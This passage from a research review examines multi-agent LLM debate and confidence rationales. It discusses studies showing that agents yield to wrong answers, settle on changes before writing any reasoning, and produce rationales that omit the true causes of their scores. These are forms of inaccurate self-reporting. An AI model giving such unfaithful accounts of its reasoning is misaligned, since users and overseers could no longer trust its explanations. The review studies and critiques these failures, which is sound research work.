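| The wrong answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| With a claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| With irrelevant reasoning | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| With wrong reasoning about the question | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

The irrelevant reasoning contained only general praise for the option, for instance that it was consistent with the main idea of the question, and nothing about the subject. Compared with a bare claim, it made GPT-4o more likely to adopt the wrong answer and DeepSeek's model less likely. Even for GPT-4o the effect is uncertain, because in a further experiment with different materials, irrelevant reasoning raised the rate of adopting the wrong answer by only 2 points over showing that answer alone. Wrong reasoning about the question itself was more persuasive than irrelevant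 reasoning for all three models, but it was also about 100 tokens longer.

The rates themselves are weak evidence about ordinary debates, because the sample was selected for easily misled cases and because in 193 of the 500, GPT-4o had originally chosen the answer that the other agent now proposed. When it "adopted" that answer, it may only have been returning to its own view.

An agent influenced by irrelevant reasoning might write that the opposing argument was sound. That rationale would correctly report the argument's influence but misjudge its quality. Changing the input can expose a false claim about influence, but someone has to read the argument to judge whether it is sound.

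### Changes settled before the agent writes

An agent usually writes some reasoning before it gives its new answer. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents make up their minds during this writing by stopping them before they could write anything. They ran debates among three copies of a small open model on knowledge questions, moral and policy dilemmas, and requests that a model might have to refuse. In each round, an agent read its own and the others' latest responses, wrote its reasoning and answered. In a control condition, called reflection, it went through the same rounds without seeing the other agents' responses.

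For each response in which an agent had changed its answer, the researchers went back to the point where the agent had read the messages but written nothing. They added the opening of the final-answer line and checked which option the model gave the highest probability. If it was the answer the agent gave after reasoning, they counted the change as settled before the reasoning began.

| Model | Already settled, debate | Already settled, reflection |
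|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

Some questions produce more changes than others, so Batra and colleagues also compared debate with reflection on the same questions. The average gap between the two was 40.9 percentage points for Qwen, 15.6 for Llama and 35.9 for Gemma.

Part of the gap may arise because, in a debate, the new answer is usually already in the prompt, where another agent has just proposed it, and this makes an early match more likely. Agents that kept their answers may be only a weak check on this explanation. Although 97–99% of them already favored those answers before writing, the sample wasn't restricted to agents facing disagreement, so many may have had no rival answer in their prompts.

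Two further controls, on Qwen only, replaced the agent's reasoning with other text. Repeating a neutral sentence left the gap between debate and reflection intact, at 62.9% to 15.6%. Reasoning that the model had written for a different question shrank the gap to 4.6 points. Batra and colleagues conclude that arbitrary reasoning does not preserve the effect. This is true of the gap, but the gap shrank mainly because the figure for reflection more than doubled, to 48.0%, while the figure for debate fell only to 52.6%. Perhaps the unrelated reasoning made the model less likely to repeat its previous answer, which is never its final answer in this sample. More than half of the changes in debate were still predictable, so this control casts more doubt on the low baseline for reflection than on the 65.4% figure for debate.

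When an agent settles on a new answer while reading the other agents' messages, the reasoning it writes afterward can't be how it reached that answer. But an agent that writes "the point about krypton convinced me" may still be right, because that point could have convinced it as it read.

Batra and colleagues studied only answers, whereas in Collaborative Calibration the score follows the rationale, but their method would work for scores too. A researcher could make the agent give a score as soon as it has read the debate, then compare this with the score it gives after writing its rationale. The comparison would be informative only when the debate had changed the score by a lot, since a model that nearly always gives 97 or 99 will produce matching scores by chance. Gemma 3 27B stores part of its confidence estimate while it is answering, so it would not be surprising if many early scores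 matched the later ones.

### What in a message has the influence

Batra and colleagues also took messages apart to see what made agents change. They measured how far a message pulled an agent from its own answer X towards another agent's answer Y:

m = log p(Y) − log p(X)

Each increase of 1 in m multiplies the odds of Y over X by about 2.7. For Qwen, the other agents' bare answers raised m by 0.59, which multiplies the odds by 1.8. Their reasoning without the final-answer line raised it by 1.31, which multiplies the odds by 3.7. The researchers therefore attribute 69% of the influence on Qwen, and 60% of the influence on Gemma, to reasoning.

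This seems to conflict with the GPT-4o results, in which the others' choices were enough in twice as many cases as reasoning added. But the two studies attribute effects to reasoning differently. Hao and colleagues credit reasoning only with what it adds to the choices. Batra and colleagues credit it with everything that happens when the final line is missing, though an argument for neon will normally reveal that the answer is neon. The agents in Batra and colleagues' study also had only two others to read, which limits how much the number supporting an answer could sway them. Neither study shows how much an argument would matter to an agent that couldn't tell how many others supported it.

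The label on a message also affects how much it influences an agent. The researchers swapped the text marked as an agent's own last opinion with the text of an agent that disagreed. The same text had more influence when it was labelled as the agent's own, by 0.75 in log-odds for Qwen, 1.09 for Llama and 1.30 for Gemma, or between about two and four times the odds. Moving the text elsewhere in the prompt had almost no effect.

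Collaborative Calibration assigns answers to its agents, and the prompt labels these answers as the agents' own. If GPT-3.5 responds to such labels as these models do, the label alone makes an agent more likely to keep its assigned answer through the debate, and the agent is unlikely to report this influence.

Descriptions of the other agent also had an effect. Giving it a strong rather than a poor track record raised m by 0.56 for Qwen, 0.88 for Llama and 1.91 for Gemma. Calling it a professor rather than a member of the public raised m by 0.08 for Qwen, 0.01 for Llama and 0.79 for Gemma. The ratings that accompany arguments in Collaborative Calibration, such as "excellent", might work like a track record, but Batra and colleagues did not test ratings.

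### Agreement in words only

An agent's comments on an argument can change a lot while its answer stays the same. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had models debate 50 survey questions on political and social issues, such as whether a university education matters more for boys than for girls. They debated in groups of two or three, drawn from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Thinking Machines' Inkling. In each turn, an agent replied to another agent's argument, labeled how far it agreed, and gave its current answer to the survey question. Each turn was friendly, hostile or neutral. The instruction for a friendly turn was to look for common ground, the instruction for a hostile turn was to test each position and agree only for a substantive reason, and a neutral turn had no added instruction.

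Depending on the group, agents reported strong agreement in 70.7–96.3% of friendly replies and 9.5–19.3% of hostile ones. The difference also appeared in the text of the replies. A model from outside the groups read a sample of them without seeing the labels or the tone, and it chose the same label 81.8–92.2% of the time. Yet agents changed their answers in only about 4–5% of the sampled turns in two-member debates. Across groups, 92.2–96.6% of final answers matched the initial ones.

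So one line in a prompt can determine whether an agent calls an argument convincing. If the agent in the opening case wrote that the opposing argument was sound, it may have been following a cooperative tone, and its confidence score may have dropped for some other reason.

However, what agents said was still somewhat related to their answers. When an agent strongly agreed with another's objection, it always changed its answer in groups built from one model or one family of models, and did so 55% of the time in mixed groups, though there were at most 20 such cases in each kind of group. Agents that disagreed with an objection changed their answers at most 3.1% of the time. Qian did not assign the labels, so these figures show only that concessions and changed answers occur together. An agent also writes both in the same response, where it has reason to keep them consistent.

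Qian's measurements of probability come closest to confidence scores. When another agent had objected, the probability that Qwen3.8-27B gave to the option it held rose by 3.0 percentage points on average, and Inkling's fell by 1.3. Qian also asked each model to rate its own earlier statement from 1 to 7, after either the other agent's argument or neutral filler of similar length. When both agents were reporting disagreement, the argument did lower Qwen's average rating, from 6.74 after filler to 5.81, but Inkling's barely changed, from 6.97 to 6.84.

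Since only the incoming message differed, the arguments must have lowered Qwen's ratings. This is good evidence that an argument can make a model less committed to what it wrote without changing its answer, although the message also revealed that the other agent disagreed. The result also means that an agent's measured loss of confidence can depend on how a researcher asks. From the same debates, one could report that Qwen's confidence held steady or that it dropped by a full point.

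Stating an answer seems to raise a model's confidence too. Qwen gave its initial answer a probability of 45.9% when it saw only the question and had to choose at once, and 93.0% when that answer was in the prompt. Qian attributes the increase to having stated an answer. The second prompt also included the other agent's initial answer, so agreement between the agents may have contributed.

### Confidence that rises on both sides

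*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) measured stated confidence during the debate itself, by having models bet on their chances of winning at the opening, the rebuttal and the close. In debates between different models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average rose from 67% to 74% to 83%, and a DeepSeek chat model's rose from 75% to 78% to 80%. Gemini 2.0 Flash was an exception, staying at about 64–65%. The averages are rough, since each covers only 12 or 13 debates.

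One debater may have good reason to become more confident, but the two sides' chances of winning can't both go up. Arguing for a position may itself raise a model's confidence in it, and the one-sided arguments that agents write in Collaborative Calibration could have this effect. If they raised an agent's later score, a rationale about "group consensus" and "new observations" would omit one of the causes. However, the bets were about winning rather than being correct, so the result may not apply to Collaborative Calibration.

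### Why some agents yield and others hardly move

GPT-4o agents that had kept their answers when reconsidering alone still adopted another agent's answer 29% of the time. In Batra and colleagues' longest debates, which ran for twelve rounds, 94–99% of initially divided groups became unanimous, compared with roughly 36% under reflection. Qian's agents kept more than 90% of their answers.

Much of the conflict comes from which questions the researchers counted. Hao and colleagues looked only at questions on which the agents disagreed. If they had included the other questions and no agent had changed its answer there, the 960 cases in which an agent followed the others' choices would be 3.9% of all 24,500 answers, close to Qian's figure per turn. In about 14,000 cases that GPT-4o and Qwen3-Plus had both answered correctly, GPT-4o also gave up the right answer only 5% of the time when three of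 four invented agents backed the same wrong one. Qian's agents had few disagreements to yield on, because they strongly agreed with most of what they read, even without a friendly instruction.

This can't be the whole explanation, because Qian also ran debates in which one agent had secret instructions to oppose the other. The opposed agents reported disagreement three times as often, but 7.7% changed their answers, hardly more than the 6.4% in the original debates.

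Agents can evidently converge on questions that have no right answer, even though they can't discover that they have made a mistake. Batra and colleagues included policy questions and moral dilemmas, which, like survey questions, have no right answer. Debate made Qwen3.5-9B's groups unanimous more often than reflection did, by 34 percentage points on the policy questions and 37 on the moral dilemmas.

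The choice of models probably matters more. Batra and colleagues used models with 8 to 10 billion parameters and Hao and colleagues mainly used GPT-4o, while Qian's models were newer and reasoned before every reply. But not all newer models are steadier. When asked to reconsider MMLU-Pro questions without other agents, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%.

The prompts also differed. GPT-4o saw up to four rival choices at once and was reminded of its own answer but not its reasons. Qian's agents replied to one argument at a time and could reread the paragraph they had first written to defend their view. No study has varied these conditions one by one on the same questions. Collaborative Calibration combines an older model, visible headcounts and assigned answers, so its agents seem more likely to behave like Hao and colleagues' than like Qian's.

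### When consensus is a poor reason

An agent might truthfully write that it lowered its score because four of the other five disagreed. Whether this is a good reason depends on how those four reached their answer.

Suppose there are two possible answers, and an agent with a confidence of 0.8 in its answer sees four other agents disagree and one agree. Each of the others is right 60% of the time. The agent starts with odds of 4 to 1 in favor of its answer. Each independent dissenter divides the odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and the supporter multiplies them by 1.5. The odds become 4 / 1.5³ = 1.19, so the confidence should drop to 0.54. If three of the dissenters merely copied the fourth, the four count as one dissenter, who cancels out the supporter, and the confidence should stay at 0.8. The rationale would be equally faithful in both cases, but it would give a good reason for lowering the confidence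 only if the dissenters were independent.

Debate moves agents towards the situation with the copies. Batra and colleagues converted the correlation ρ between three agents' correctness into an effective number of independent voters:

n = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

A group of three agents counts as three voters if they err independently and as one if they are always right or wrong together. On questions that initially divided them, agents counted as 1.02 to 1.07 voters after twelve rounds of debate, depending on the model, and as 1.70 to 2.10 after twelve rounds of reflection alone. In the three-round debates, groups were unanimously wrong more often than under reflection, by 3.1 percentage points for Qwen, 7.4 for Llama and 3.6 for Gemma. The majority vote was about one point more accurate after debate than before it for Qwen and Gemma, while Llama's gain was too small to distinguish from chance. When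 groups that started with a two-to-one split became unanimous, they settled on the initial majority's answer 73–83% of the time.

In *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked how communication between agents affects confidence scores based on the share of votes. When agents answered school mathematics questions independently, the share of votes understated their accuracy because the wrong votes were scattered over many different answers. The share of votes overstated their accuracy when they passed messages along a chain and answered questions that invite common misconceptions. These two examples differ in the questions as well as the communication, so they don't isolate the effect of communication. The comparison of debate with reflection is better controlled because it uses the same agents and questions.

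Huang and colleagues then trained a program, CAGE-CAL, to estimate whether a group's answer is correct. Its inputs include who could read whose messages, which agents tend to fail on the same questions, and a run in which the same agents answer without communicating. The table gives averages over five sets of questions and five patterns of communication. AUROC now measures how well the scores separate correct group answers from wrong ones.

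| Confidence score | ECE (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of votes | 0.180 | 0.728 |
| Share of votes, rescaled to match past accuracy | 0.070 | 0.726 |
| Collaborative Calibration, as adapted by Huang and colleagues | 0.225 | 0.717 |
| CAGE-CAL | **0.056** | **0.836** |

Rescaling the share of votes corrects its average level, but it can't distinguish four independent votes from one vote copied three times. CAGE-CAL is considerably better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The figures for Collaborative Calibration don't show how well the original system works, because Huang and colleagues used it as a language model that judges the group's answer. CAGE-CAL, by contrast, learned from labeled examples.

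Most of the improvement came from information about how the agents in the actual debate were related, which raised the AUROC from 0.748 to 0.813. Adding the run without communication raised it only to 0.819, an increase smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The paper attributes the improvement to the comparison with agents that don't communicate, but its results are better evidence that the value of agreement depends on how the agents are related.

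The headcounts in Collaborative Calibration are better evidence than most because they reflect the proportions of answers that the experts gave before any discussion. However, each model runs two experts, which may make the same mistakes. The published prompt doesn't give the second-stage agents any of this information. An agent that cites "group consensus" would write the same words if one expert had worked out the answer and the others had copied it.

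## Explanations built from measured disagreement

A system can measure something that causes a model's uncertainty, such as contradictions among the model's answers or among the documents it reads, and then have a model describe what was found. This way, the system doesn't have to ask the model why it is uncertain. SaySelf and CLUE both work this way. Neither involves a debate, but the approach might suit debates well because they leave a full record of who disagreed and what they argued.

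### Doubts taken from a hundred answers

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *SaySelf*, trained Mistral-7B to follow each answer with a short account of its doubts and a confidence from 1 to 10. They took 90,000 questions that require combining several facts and had the model answer each one 100 times, with its reasoning. A program grouped similar responses and kept one from each group. If none of these was correct, the researchers dropped the question. Otherwise the correct response became the answer to learn, and the size of its group, S, set the confidence:

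c = round(10 × S / 100)

GPT-4 then compared the responses and wrote the rationale. The example in its prompt is a question about which actor is married to the star of the film *Sky High*. The correct response names Kelly Preston as the star and has a share of 6%, which gives it a confidence of 1. The response naming Kristen Bell has 33%, and the one naming Kelly Clarkson has 17%. The sample rationale, written in the first person, is that the star is probably Bell rather than Preston, with some chance of Clarkson, and that the speaker is confusing Bell's voice roles with her on-screen ones.

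Most of this is a fair summary of the responses, but the remark about voice roles is a guess. Although one response describes Bell as a voice actress, the responses don't show that this is why the model picked her. Sampling shows which answers compete, but explaining why they do takes further work.

GPT-4 must write in the first person, as if it were the model, and never mention that there were several responses, because the trained model has to write its rationale after a single answer. The trained model learns to predict the doubts that GPT-4 would have found in a hundred responses. In one test, it wrote that it was unsure where the Howard Centre was, and that Letchworth was probable, Welwyn Garden City less likely, and Cambridge very unlikely. The researchers then sampled 100 responses and judged that the rationale had captured the uncertainty in them. This is plausible, since Eikema and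 colleagues also found that a trained model can predict how much its answers would vary.

The scores that came out of this training were too uniform, so a second stage used reinforcement learning. The model wrote an answer, a rationale and a score, and earned

R = 1 − 2(z − c)²

where c is the confidence rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer at 0.9 earns 0.98 and a wrong one −0.62. As with the Brier score, the model does best on average by stating its real chance of being right. (An early version of the paper has a formula that squares away the difference between right and wrong, so that a wrong answer at full confidence would earn as much as a right one.)

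The reward has no term for the rationale. But the rationale comes before the score, so this training reinforces any rationale that happens to lead to a good score, whether or not the doubts in it are real.

Including rationales in the training made the scores better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On six sets of questions, the AUROC was 0.61 to 0.73 with rationales and 0.46 to 0.50, no better than chance, when the researchers left them out. This comparison, which is missing for Collaborative Calibration, is good evidence that the text matters to the score.

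### GPT-4 as author and judge

To assess faithfulness, Xu, Wu and colleagues sampled fresh responses to 100 questions from each set and had GPT-4 rate how well each rationale explained the inconsistencies among the responses. They report that SaySelf's rationales had the highest average rating on five of the six sets. On HotpotQA, the source of the training questions, SaySelf averaged 8.3 out of 10 and the best alternative 6.7. On the sixth set, which consists of true/false questions, SaySelf averaged 5.5 and the best alternative 8.1. The researchers attribute this to such questions producing only one or two distinct responses to compare.

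The comparison favours SaySelf, because GPT-4 wrote the rationales that the model learned to imitate and then graded the results. The grading prompt also includes a sample rationale with a score of 9, the same *Sky High* rationale that GPT-4 was given as an example when it wrote the training data. The alternatives were not trained in that style. Two PhD students rated 200 cases with the same instructions, and their ratings correlated with GPT-4's at 0.89. They may have agreed because the task was clear, but they were only comparing each rationale with a set of sampled responses. A rationale can match those responses perfectly and still have no connection with the confidence score next to it.

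Xu, Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that their rationales summarise the reasoning in the sampled responses, so if that reasoning doesn't show how the model reached its answers, the rationales won't either.

SaySelf's calibration figures are now dated. Its ECE was the lowest of the methods compared on every dataset but still ranged from 0.27 to 0.39, so its confidence was typically off by about a third of the scale. Later work has mostly trained the score more directly. *Rewarding Doubt* uses reinforcement learning with a logarithmic rule like that of Zhu and colleagues. *ConfTuner* argues that training on "heuristically generated uncertainty estimates", which would include SaySelf's group sizes, has limited effectiveness. Both papers aim to make the score accurate, which is an easier problem than explaining it.

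### Conflicts in the evidence

CLUE looks for disagreement in what the model reads. Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, gave models a claim and two passages of evidence, and had them decide whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is neutral. CLUE measures the model's uncertainty as the entropy of its probabilities for these three verdicts:

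u = −Σ P(y) log P(y)

Probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 give an entropy of 0.39. If the model assigns most of the probability equally to two verdicts, at 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, the entropy is 0.95. The maximum is 1.10, when all three verdicts are equally likely.

CLUE next finds phrases that agree or conflict. When a language model processes a token, components called attention heads determine how much it draws on each of the other tokens. CLUE takes the last-layer head that matters most to the verdict and records how strongly it links each token in one text with each token in another. A community-detection algorithm groups the strongly linked tokens into pairs of phrases, such as one from the claim and one from the first passage. GPT-4o then labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated, and CLUE keeps the three most important pairs.

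It has two ways of getting these pairs into the explanation. The first lists them in the prompt and instructs the model to describe how each affects its confidence. The second also steers the model as it writes, by making 100 of its attention heads give each token outside the chosen phrases a hundredth of its usual weight. Sun and colleagues chose the heads that changed the entropy most when switched off one at a time.

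The explanation is less closely tied to the measured uncertainty than it may appear. The phrases come from a head chosen for its importance to the verdict, not to the entropy. The published prompt doesn't include the entropy either, so a model with an entropy of 0.39 gets the same instructions as one with an entropy of 0.95. Only the choice of heads to steer depends on their effect on the model's uncertainty.

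Sun and colleagues also checked 150 pairs by hand and found that 35 contained an incomplete or unclear phrase, such as "D" where the text had "vitamin D". GPT-4o had mislabelled 21 pairs, and 13 of those appeared in the explanations.

### Entropy-CCT

To test whether the explanations follow the model's uncertainty, Sun and colleagues adapted the Correlational Counterfactual Test, which inserts random words and checks whether explanations mention the influential ones. Their version, Entropy-CCT, measures a word's influence by how far it moves the entropy:

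Δu = |u(before) − u(after)|

The rest of the calculation is the same, so Entropy-CCT is the correlation between Δu and whether the explanation mentions the word.

The two tests can measure very different impacts for the same word. Suppose inserting a word changes the probabilities of "supports", "refutes" and "neutral" from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The verdict flips, and the original test measures an impact of 0.5. Entropy-CCT measures zero because the entropy is unchanged. Zero is the right result for an explanation of uncertainty, since the model is as unsure as before. Similarly, a debating agent that switches from xenon to neon and keeps a score of 0.7 has a change of answer to explain, but no change in confidence. Entropy-CCT also ignores the direction of a change in entropy, so an explanation that cites a word as a reason for confidence passes even if the word made the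 model less certain.

The table gives results for three open models on HealthVer, a set of health claims, and DRUID, which is closer to everyday fact-checking. The last column is the share of the supplied pairs that the explanations mentioned when CLUE used steering.

| Model and dataset | Plain prompt | CLUE, pairs in prompt | CLUE, with steering | Supplied pairs mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
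| Qwen2.5-14B, HealthVer | −0.028 | 0.006 | 0.033 | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DRUID | −0.080 | 0.089 | 0.102 | 28% |
| OLMo 2 13B, HealthVer | −0.100 | 0.005 | 0.020 | 23% |
| OLMo 2 13B, DRUID | −0.130 | 0.014 | 0.099 | 15% |
| Gemma 2 9B, HealthVer | −0.105 | 0.007 | 0.021 | 39% |
| Gemma 2 9B, DRUID | −0.120 | 0.043 | 0.098 | 30% |

The plain prompt asked the model to find the three most influential pairs of phrases itself and explain how they affected its confidence. In all six settings, the words it mentioned tended to be those that had changed its uncertainty less. This is the study's most useful result for anyone who relies on confidence rationales, because Collaborative Calibration also just asks models to explain their confidence. One possible reason for the result is that a random adjective confuses a model most when it makes no sense in its sentence, and a model summarising that sentence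 would leave the adjective out.

The result doesn't hold in every case. Plain prompting gave +0.08 for Qwen on HealthVer with a third passage of evidence, and +0.12 for a DeepSeek model trained to reason. CLUE with steering gave +0.13 and +0.18, respectively. The DeepSeek model mentioned 67% of the supplied pairs.

CLUE's correlations are positive but small. If half of the inserted words mattered and the explanations mentioned half of the inserted words overall, a correlation of 0.10 would mean that they mentioned 55% of the words that mattered and 45% of those that didn't, a difference a reader could hardly rely on. Four of the six results with steering are statistically significant at the 1% level, but the calculation treats 7,200 insertions as independent when they come from only 600 claims, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the significance levels suggest.

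The models also often left out the pairs they were given. Even in the best of the six settings, with steering, Qwen's explanations mentioned fewer than half of the supplied pairs, and 53% of the pairs they did mention were not among those supplied. Measuring a source of uncertainty first doesn't guarantee that the explanation will be about it.

### What readers preferred

Sun and colleagues also had 12 people rank explanations for 40 claims. For each claim, participants saw one explanation from the plain prompt and one from each of the two versions of CLUE, all written by Qwen. The explanations were neutrally labeled and shown in random order. Participants ranked one of CLUE's two explanations first 73% of the time for helpfulness, 76% for avoiding redundancy, 72% for both coverage and consistency with the evidence, and 68% for overall quality.

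Two of the three explanations came from CLUE, so random rankings would put one of them first about 67% of the time. Compared with that baseline, people showed practically no preference on overall quality. The average ranks were also nearly equal, at 1.97 for the plain prompt, 1.91 for CLUE without steering and 1.93 for CLUE with steering. The raters agreed little with one another on most criteria.

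These figures are weak evidence for the mild trade-off that Sun and colleagues see between faithfulness and plausibility. Steering did best on Entropy-CCT, while the version without steering ranked slightly higher for overall quality. They suggest that a model forced to stick to fragments like "D" writes less fluently. They may well be right, but the gap in average rank was only 0.02, and people ranked the steered explanations higher on three of the five criteria, including helpfulness. Better evidence for the trade-off is that CLUE with steering improved Entropy-CCT by 0.18 over the plain prompt for Qwen on DRUID, with little effect on readers' rankings.

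### Causes the method doesn't look for

CLUE always supplies three pairs of phrases, whatever made the model uncertain. Sun and colleagues say it doesn't cover uncertainty caused by too little evidence, gaps in the model's knowledge, or conflicts between the evidence and what the model learned in training. Suppose both passages say that a vitamin prevents colds, but the model learned in training that it doesn't. The passages agree with each other and with the claim, so CLUE would have the model explain its doubts by describing three agreements.

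SaySelf has a different limitation. A model that gives the same wrong answer 100 times shows no disagreement, however weak its reasoning. To create the training data, SaySelf instructs GPT-4 to return "N/A" when the incorrect responses are consistent with the correct one, so the method misses any reason for doubt that doesn't lead to different answers.

An ordinary rationale could in principle mention any of these causes. An explanation built from a measurement can cover only what somebody chose to measure, but readers know what was checked and can repeat the check.

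### Using the record of a debate

Collaborative Calibration already does much of the measuring. The system has the experts' first answers, the headcounts, the arguments, their ratings, and the scores before and after deliberation. A program could compare the experts' reasoning as SaySelf compares sampled responses, and report that two of the six had mixed up neon and xenon because both were discovered in 1898. A user would learn far more about the question from that than from "many factors". But it would not explain why a particular neon agent wrote 0.60, since the second-stage agents never see how the experts reasoned.

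The record alone can't explain that score either, because it doesn't show which parts of the input changed the number. That again takes reruns with parts of the input removed. Say the agent started at 0.75 and the reruns give these (invented) average scores:

| | No opposing argument | Opposing argument |
|---|---|---|
| No headcount | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Headcount | 0.66 | 0.60 |

The score fell by 0.15. Removing only the headcount recovers 0.12 and removing only the argument recovers 0.06. These add up to more than the whole drop because each has a larger effect when the other is present. Shapley values avoid this by averaging each part's effect over the orders in which the parts could be added. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) lists them among the standard ways of scoring parts of an input. The headcount lowers the score by 0.09 without the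 argument and by 0.12 with it, so its share is the average, 0.105. The argument's share is the average of 0.03 and 0.06, or 0.045, and the two shares add up to 0.15.

The system could then tell the user that confidence fell from 0.75 to 0.60, with about 70% of the drop due to the number of agents who disagreed and 30% due to the argument about xenon. A fixed template that fills in the numbers and quotes the argument would be duller but safer than letting a model phrase this freely, since CLUE's results suggest the model might leave out half of the explanation.

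This takes more runs than asking for a rationale. Testing two factors requires four versions of the prompt, and testing five requires 32, with each version run many times. It might be worth doing on a sample of debates to find out which causes usually dominate. The effect of the prompt's wording would still not be measured unless someone varied that as well.

### What a stated score misses

Some of the information that bears on whether an answer is right may never appear in usable form in a debate's text and numbers. *When Words Fall Short* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of producing a confidence score. In the first, RLCR, the model is trained with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers and well-calibrated scores, and it then reasons about its confidence and states a number. In the second, a separate model of the same design, the estimator, reads the question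 and the response and converts its own activations at the last token into a score. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B.

| Confidence score | HotpotQA: AUROC | HotpotQA: Brier | Mathematics: AUROC | Mathematics: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the model (RLCR) | 0.596 | 0.244 | 0.625 | 0.184 |
| Estimator, reading responses from a model trained only to answer | 0.757 | 0.195 | 0.862 | 0.107 |
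| Estimator, reading RLCR's responses | 0.753 | 0.201 | 0.828 | 0.126 |
| IPoET | **0.800** | **0.184** | **0.878** | **0.100** |

The estimator was far better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Earlier studies had found the opposite, and Xu, Wang and colleagues think this was because those estimators had trained for too long. In their own runs, extra training worsened the estimator's Brier score on unfamiliar questions from 0.184 to 0.258.

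The third row matters most for confidence rationales. RLCR's responses include the model's reasoning about its own confidence, and the estimator did slightly worse with these responses than with ones that lacked such reasoning. The two sets of responses came from differently trained models, which may also have affected the result, but the comparison gives no sign that the estimator could use anything the model wrote about its confidence. Yoon and colleagues likewise found that reasoning about the problem improves confidence scores more than reasoning about confidence does.

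IPoET alternates between training the answering model, which writes out its reasoning, and training the estimator. The answering model is rewarded when the estimator judges its response accurately, so it learns to reason in a way that makes mistakes easier to spot. The estimator then trains on the new responses. The answering model never has to state a confidence.

Xu, Wang and colleagues conclude that a model's internal representations contain more information about its confidence than it puts into words. Their experiment supports the narrower claim that the question and response contain signs of a mistake, which a trained estimator can detect but the answering model fails to turn into a good score. The estimator reads only that text and uses its own activations, not the answering model's.

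A deliberation system could therefore get better scores from an estimator than from its agents, but the estimator's output includes no reasons. An agent asked to explain the estimator's 0.4 would produce an after-the-fact justification, as it would for a score that ConfMAD had adjusted by Platt scaling. Measuring first would work better. Because the estimator scores a response in a single pass, a program could delete one sentence of an agent's argument at a time and record how the score changes. If the score rose from 0.4 to 0.7 when the sentence about 1898 was deleted, the user would know which sentence to check.

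## Ratings of explanation quality by models and people

Another agent, a separate judge model, a program or a person can rate an explanation by reading it once, which takes much less work than rerunning the debate behind it. But a rationale can be well written and factually correct without giving the real reason for the score.

Suppose the agent defending "neon" lowers its confidence from 0.8 to 0.6, and reruns show that the four dissenters caused the whole drop. It could write "Krypton and xenon were also discovered in 1898, so the date doesn't settle the question", or it could write "Four of the other five agents disagreed with me". Only the second explanation gives the real reason, so it should get the higher rating if ratings measure faithfulness.

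The peer ratings in Collaborative Calibration would not distinguish between the two sentences. The agents rate one another's arguments for consistency, clarity and conciseness. Even if they rated rationales, both sentences would do well on all three. A consistency rating might catch a rationale that contradicts itself, but an agent can easily write a consistent rationale about something that had no effect on its score.

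### A judge model with a stricter rubric

In *The Confident Liar*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) had a separate model judge the reasoning in a two-agent debate. A Constructor argues for a position, an Auditor looks for faults in its case, and a Synthesizer reads both and gives the final answer. They designed the debate for scoring essays, solving school mathematics problems and answering factual questions, but so far have reported results only for the essays.

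In the essay task, the Constructor must argue that an essay meets a given standard without discussing its weaknesses, and the Auditor must find weaknesses without discussing strengths. GPT-4o-mini wrote both arguments, and GPT-5-mini, as judge, rated each from 1 to 3 on instruction following, justification quality and evidence grounding. Instruction following means keeping to the assigned role. The top mark for justification quality requires several claims, each connected with evidence and a conclusion, and the top mark for evidence grounding requires at least two precise references to the essay. The three ratings are added for a total of 3 to 9, but the total becomes 0 if the judge reports a critical failure, such as invented evidence or a severe contradiction. The judge was instructed to ignore whether the agent's position is correct.

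The sentence about 1898 would probably score higher on this rubric than the one about the dissenters. It connects a fact about the question with a conclusion, whereas the other relies on a headcount, which is not evidence about chemical elements.

In this debate, an explanation can be rated highly without giving the model's real reasons. A Constructor praises an essay because its prompt requires it to, and the same model would have criticised that essay as an Auditor. Either text could earn a 9, and both agents earn marks for instruction following by staying on their assigned side.

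Keramati and colleagues also recorded the probability the model gave to each token it wrote. These probabilities were high at the start of an argument, dropped sharply within the first 50 tokens, stayed level through the middle and became erratic towards the end. In the middle, they were about 0.05 higher for Constructors than for Auditors, possibly because a critic has more directions to choose from.

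The table shows how the token probabilities relate to the judge's ratings. The first four rows are rank correlations, which are 1 if the arguments are in the same order on both measures and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| Judge's rating | Constructor | Auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.384 | 0.170 |
| Justification quality | 0.319 | 0.231 |
| Evidence grounding | 0.289 | 0.103 |
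| Total | 0.350 | 0.202 |
| Critical failures (AUROC) | 0.804 | 0.634 |

These figures are inflated because the researchers chose the best of many summaries of the token probabilities, such as their average, spread and slope over different stretches of the text. They kept the strongest result for each of two sets of essays and averaged the two. Some of the summaries would have correlated with the ratings by chance. Even if the correlation is 0.35, the two rankings share only about 12% of their variation. The results don't include accuracy, so they don't show whether highly rated arguments led the Synthesizer to better scores.

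Even a stronger correlation wouldn't be evidence of faithfulness, because the judge may rate conventional prose higher, and conventional prose is also easy to predict. Keramati and colleagues acknowledge that both the token probabilities and the judge's ratings could reflect after-the-fact justification.

### Support in the supplied evidence

In *The Reasoning Trap*, Shin (2026) checks explanations claim by claim. The paper is a single-author preprint and some of its figures conflict, so its results need replication more than most.

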